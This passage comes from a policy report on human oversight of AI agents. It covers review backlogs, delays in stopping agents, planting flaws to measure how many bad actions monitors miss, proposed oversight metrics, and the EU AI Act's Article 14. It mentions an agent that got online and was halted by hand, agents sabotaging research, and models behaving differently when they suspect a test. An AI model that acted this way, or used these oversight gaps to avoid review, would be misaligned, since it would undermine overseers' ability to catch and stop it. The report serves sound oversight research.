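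Pistillo and colleagues fear the agents would meanwhile keep acting and produce more flags. They also think long delays might push companies to let AI end jobs or withdraw access without waiting for a person. This might well be right in an emergency. They ask only that companies report such cases separately, so that a falling backlog isn't mistaken for the work of human reviewers.

A backlog is much less dangerous if the agents stop while they wait, but stopping them can be slow. In the OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026, described earlier, the flag took up to 15 minutes and human review began three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours more. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, the run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to end it by hand.

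About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had started looking, so more reviewers would have made little difference. An agent writing 35 tokens a second would have produced 315,000 tokens between the alert and the end of the run, which would take someone more than 16 hours to read. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

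Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. Separate figures would show which of these steps a company is slow at.

A company can calculate the delay before review only for flags that someone reviews. Anthropic's usual delay of less than a week describes only the 50 or so flagged transcripts that people read each week, and nobody opens the other 99,950. Many of those are probably false alarms that AI was right to set aside. But a company could shorten its average delay by reading fewer flags, so it should also report how many it leaves unread.

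### Planting flaws

None of the three shares in the catch formula is easy to observe in ordinary work, because nobody knows how many bad actions went unnoticed. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a company plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, throughout its agents' activity. Because the company would know where every flaw was, it could count how many got past both the monitors and the people.

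US regulators already require tests of this kind in other fields. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know, alongside samples from patients. Laboratories that don't take part face sanctions.

The sampling formula also gives the number of flaws a company would need to plant to estimate the share it misses. If it plants 60 and catches them all, that share is probably below 5%. To show that it misses less than 1%, it would have to plant 300 and catch every one. More realistically, if it planted 260 over a year, or five a week, and missed 52, it could estimate its miss rate at 20%, give or take five percentage points. That many flaws would take up a tenth of the readings at Anthropic if every one reached a person, but planting them would be worthwhile because the debate lacks a measured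 miss rate.

A company can also test one stage at a time. Placing flaws in agents' transcripts tests the whole chain, but the company can test the reviewers alone by putting flaws directly in their queue. If reviewers recognise 80% of the flaws in their queue but the company catches only 7% of those placed in transcripts, most flaws are being missed before they reach the reviewers.

Planted flaws may make oversight look better than it is. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and models behave differently when they suspect a test, and reviewers who know that five flaws a week are coming may look harder for them. Planted flaws also can't reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of. Reviewers can find these by reading random transcripts, but they would find rare problems very slowly this way, so a company would want to use both methods.

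Chan and colleagues propose a more contained version. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments, insert security holes or manipulate test results inside a copy of its research environment, then report the share of attempts that its oversight caught. Using a copy avoids the risk of leaving a planted flaw in real code, but agents and reviewers may behave differently there. The test also doesn't show how often agents would do such things without instructions, so a company that caught 90% of the attempts still wouldn't know how many to expect in practice.

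### Figures companies could report

That test is one of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 to track the automation of AI research. Several others would measure quantities that people now have to guess.

| What a company would record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Hours that people give to review | Leaves out how well they review |
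| Which actions agents may take, and with what approval | How many approvals people ought to be giving | Practice may differ from the rules |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people do more than accept recommendations | Relies on staff's own judgement |
| Attempts by agents to undermine research | How much oversight agents need | Leaves out attempts that nobody detects |
| Defects in random samples of output | How many problems get past review | People disagree about what a defect is |

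Chan and colleagues think that the first three are the easiest for companies to start with, that recording agents' attempts to undermine research takes somewhat more effort, and that tracking defects takes the most. But the first three describe effort and rules, while tracking defects comes closest to showing whether review works. A company that stopped after the first three could report thousands of reviewer-hours without knowing whether its reviewers caught anything.

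Incident counts are especially easy to misread. If people detect four attempts in a year and have a 7.2% chance of catching each one, there were probably about 56 attempts. If the company then improved its oversight and caught half of all attempts, it would report about 28 incidents the next year even though its agents had behaved no worse. An incident count means little without an estimate of the chance of catching each attempt, which the company could get by planting flaws.

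Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues accept that outsiders might struggle to verify them. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest that companies report only to auditors or governments, or that governments publish totals for the whole industry. An industry total would protect secrets, but it could hide a company that does almost no review if several others review carefully.

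### What the law asks for

The main legal text on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

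Article 14 sets no ratio of systems to people and no share of actions that people must review. The only number it gives is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Requiring two reviewers for each of the 100,000 approvals in the earlier example would double the work.

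The article doesn't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms that these dates apply to the human oversight requirement.

Even then, the article may not apply to most agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that ranks university applicants would probably qualify, while one that writes research code inside an AI company probably wouldn't. The paper also finds the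 Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

American proposals have focused on shutting systems down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system. In September, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Neither the United States nor Europe appears to have a general rule on how many agents one person may oversee, or how much of their work a person must read.

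A fixed share would be a crude rule. A company that had to read 1% of its transcripts could choose the shortest and dullest ones. If it had to read a random 1%, it would learn a lot about how often its agents went wrong but would still miss 99% of irreversible actions. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum catch rate for planted flaws, human approval for listed actions, or a maximum time to stop an agent. Article 14 comes closest to the last of these. It requires that people be able to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt, but it sets no time limit.
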